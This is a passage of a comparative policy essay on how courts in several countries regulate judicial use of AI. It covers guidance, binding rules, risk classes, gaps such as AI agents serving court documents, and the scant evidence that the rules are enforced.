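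England has moved faster than the EU. English judges issued their first guidance in December 2023 and had replaced it twice by the end of 2025, while the EU's rules for court tools, set out in a 2024 law, will not apply until December 2027. Guidance is easier to change than law because nobody's rights or contracts depend on its exact wording. For the same reason, it gives a losing party little help in challenging a decision.

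In the United States, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025. It allows courts to experiment with AI but warns them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. It also asks users to verify all output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The guidance leaves binding rules to each court, so a litigant's protection can depend on which judge gets the case. Protection also varied by judge before the guidance, when Judge Julien Neals had banned AI in his own chambers.

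In July 2025 California's Judicial Council required every state court to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it by mid-December. The policy must cover all work by staff and any work by judges outside adjudication. A separate advisory standard covers adjudication. New York's court system issued an interim policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to approved tools and requires training.

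| Instrument | Status and author | Court-provided tools | Disclosure to parties | Main bans or limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Binding; judicial council | Preferred; private ones allowed if the court has none | Judge's choice | Four excessive-risk uses; outside models for high-risk tasks | National committee can reclassify, audit and refer |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for court tools; legislature | No preference | Required for natural persons | General bans on some AI practices | National supervisor; fines |
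| CEPEJ | Advisory; Council of Europe body | Customised tools preferred | Recommended | Advises against several judicial uses | None |
| UNESCO | Advisory; UN agency | Left to courts | Openness recommended | AI in place of human judgment | None |
| China, 2022 Opinions | Judicial policy; top court | Courts must develop a system | Systems must explain their functions and limits | Unlawful technology; AI decisions | Court hierarchy |
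| Shenzhen, agents | Reference; court and research institutes | Certified components only | Not among the four bans | Four prohibitions | No penalty of its own |
| England and Wales | Guidance and position statement; judges | Approved tools only | No general duty | AI may not decide outcomes | Judicial leadership |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance; courts' administration | Left to each court | Judges should consider it | Warns against delegating decisions | Each court |
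| California | Binding on courts, advisory for judging; judicial council | Left to each court | Required for public content made wholly by AI | Confidential data in public tools | Each court |
| Kerala, India | Binding on district courts; High Court | Approved tools only | Internal record | AI findings and judgments | Discipline |
| Kenya | Binding; judiciary | Prior approval for all; outside tools barred from case files | Disclosure is a principle; details left open | Drafting judgments with outside tools | Committee approval and incident register |

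### What the risk classes miss

The bans overlap less than their wording suggests. Brazil's courts may not use emotion recognition at all, whereas the EU's ban covers only workplaces and schools. A tool that read a witness's face for signs of distress would be forbidden in São Paulo but only classed as high-risk in Lisbon. CEPEJ uses the EU's list of bans as an illustration for countries outside the EU, and a court that adopted the list unchanged would have the same gap.

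Risk classes also reflect danger to the parties more than danger to judges. Brazil counts software that detects departures from usual patterns of decisions as low-risk if it only supports the court internally and helps standardise case law. The EU exempts similar software if it does not replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. This is reasonable from the tenant's point of view, because the software examines past judgments and not her case, but a court president could use it to find the judge who gives tenants the largest reductions. Brazil's council cites judges' independence as one reason for its four bans, yet it puts this software in its lowest risk class.

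The European Commission's draft treats a system that assigns cases by specialisation, workload and holidays as ordinary administration, although the Council of Europe regards case allocation as a matter of judicial independence. The EU's classification makes some sense, because a simple workload formula does not need the same controls as a drafting tool. But judges who suspect manipulation would have to rely on other law to see how the software works.

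Agents can do serious harm without deciding anything. Suppose an agent in the rent dispute looks up the tenant's address and sends the summons to the flat after she has moved out. She misses the hearing and the landlord wins by default. Shenzhen's guidelines list serving documents as a promising use for agents, and their ban on delegated decisions would not apply here. The guidelines do mention the risk that an agent will depart from legal procedure, and their other bans would preserve an audit trail. The Commission's draft does not class address searches or the sending of documents as high-risk. A sensible extra rule would bar courts from giving a default judgment based on an agent's delivery until a person has checked the address.

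Brazilian and EU rules also don't clearly require anyone to add the 400 missing tenant wins to the rent database. Brazil requires representative data for developing and training models, and the EU sets quality standards for the data used to train, validate and test them. A search database isn't used for any of these purposes if the assistant only consults it when a judge asks a question. A regulator might still treat the database as part of the system, and the EU's general duty of accuracy could help justify requiring the additions.

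### Who has enforced any of this?

There is little evidence that anyone has enforced these rules against a court, a ministry or a supplier. Faulty judgments have had consequences mainly because the losing side appealed or complained. A US appeals court took a case away from Judge Henry Wingate, and a Quebec judge set aside the arbitrator's award. Neither needed a rule about AI, because ordinary law already required real parties, real sources and a decision by the appointed person. In Brazil's hidden-instruction cases, the reported penalties fell on lawyers, under general rules on litigation misconduct.

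Binding rules do not guarantee a remedy. In Chubut, a judge's breach of the province's AI rules does not by itself void the judgment. In South Korea's dispute over the 2022 privacy assessment, the body that had to comply with the rule also interpreted it, and a member of parliament raised the challenge.

It is almost as hard to tell whether individuals comply. Neals's ban did not stop his intern, although a ban should be easiest to enforce in a small office with one judge. In a court system with thousands of staff who can use chatbots on their phones, a ban without a good approved alternative will probably lead staff to hide their use.

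China offers the clearest case of courts carrying out a policy's instruction to build AI systems. The top court launched Faxin before its own deadline. Outsiders have much less evidence on whether courts follow the limits in the same policy, because courts would have to open their records to show that judges reached their own decisions.

Brazil is in the best position to produce evidence of compliance, because its rules create records that an auditor could compare. If a court registered its assistant as a search aid, but its internal system tagged 9,000 draft judgments as AI-assisted in a year, the national committee could see from those two records that the classification was wrong, without reading any prompts. It could then publish how many tools it has reclassified and why. Kenya's committee could likewise publish how many systems it has refused and why, because a list of approvals alone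 would not show whether it had ever refused one.
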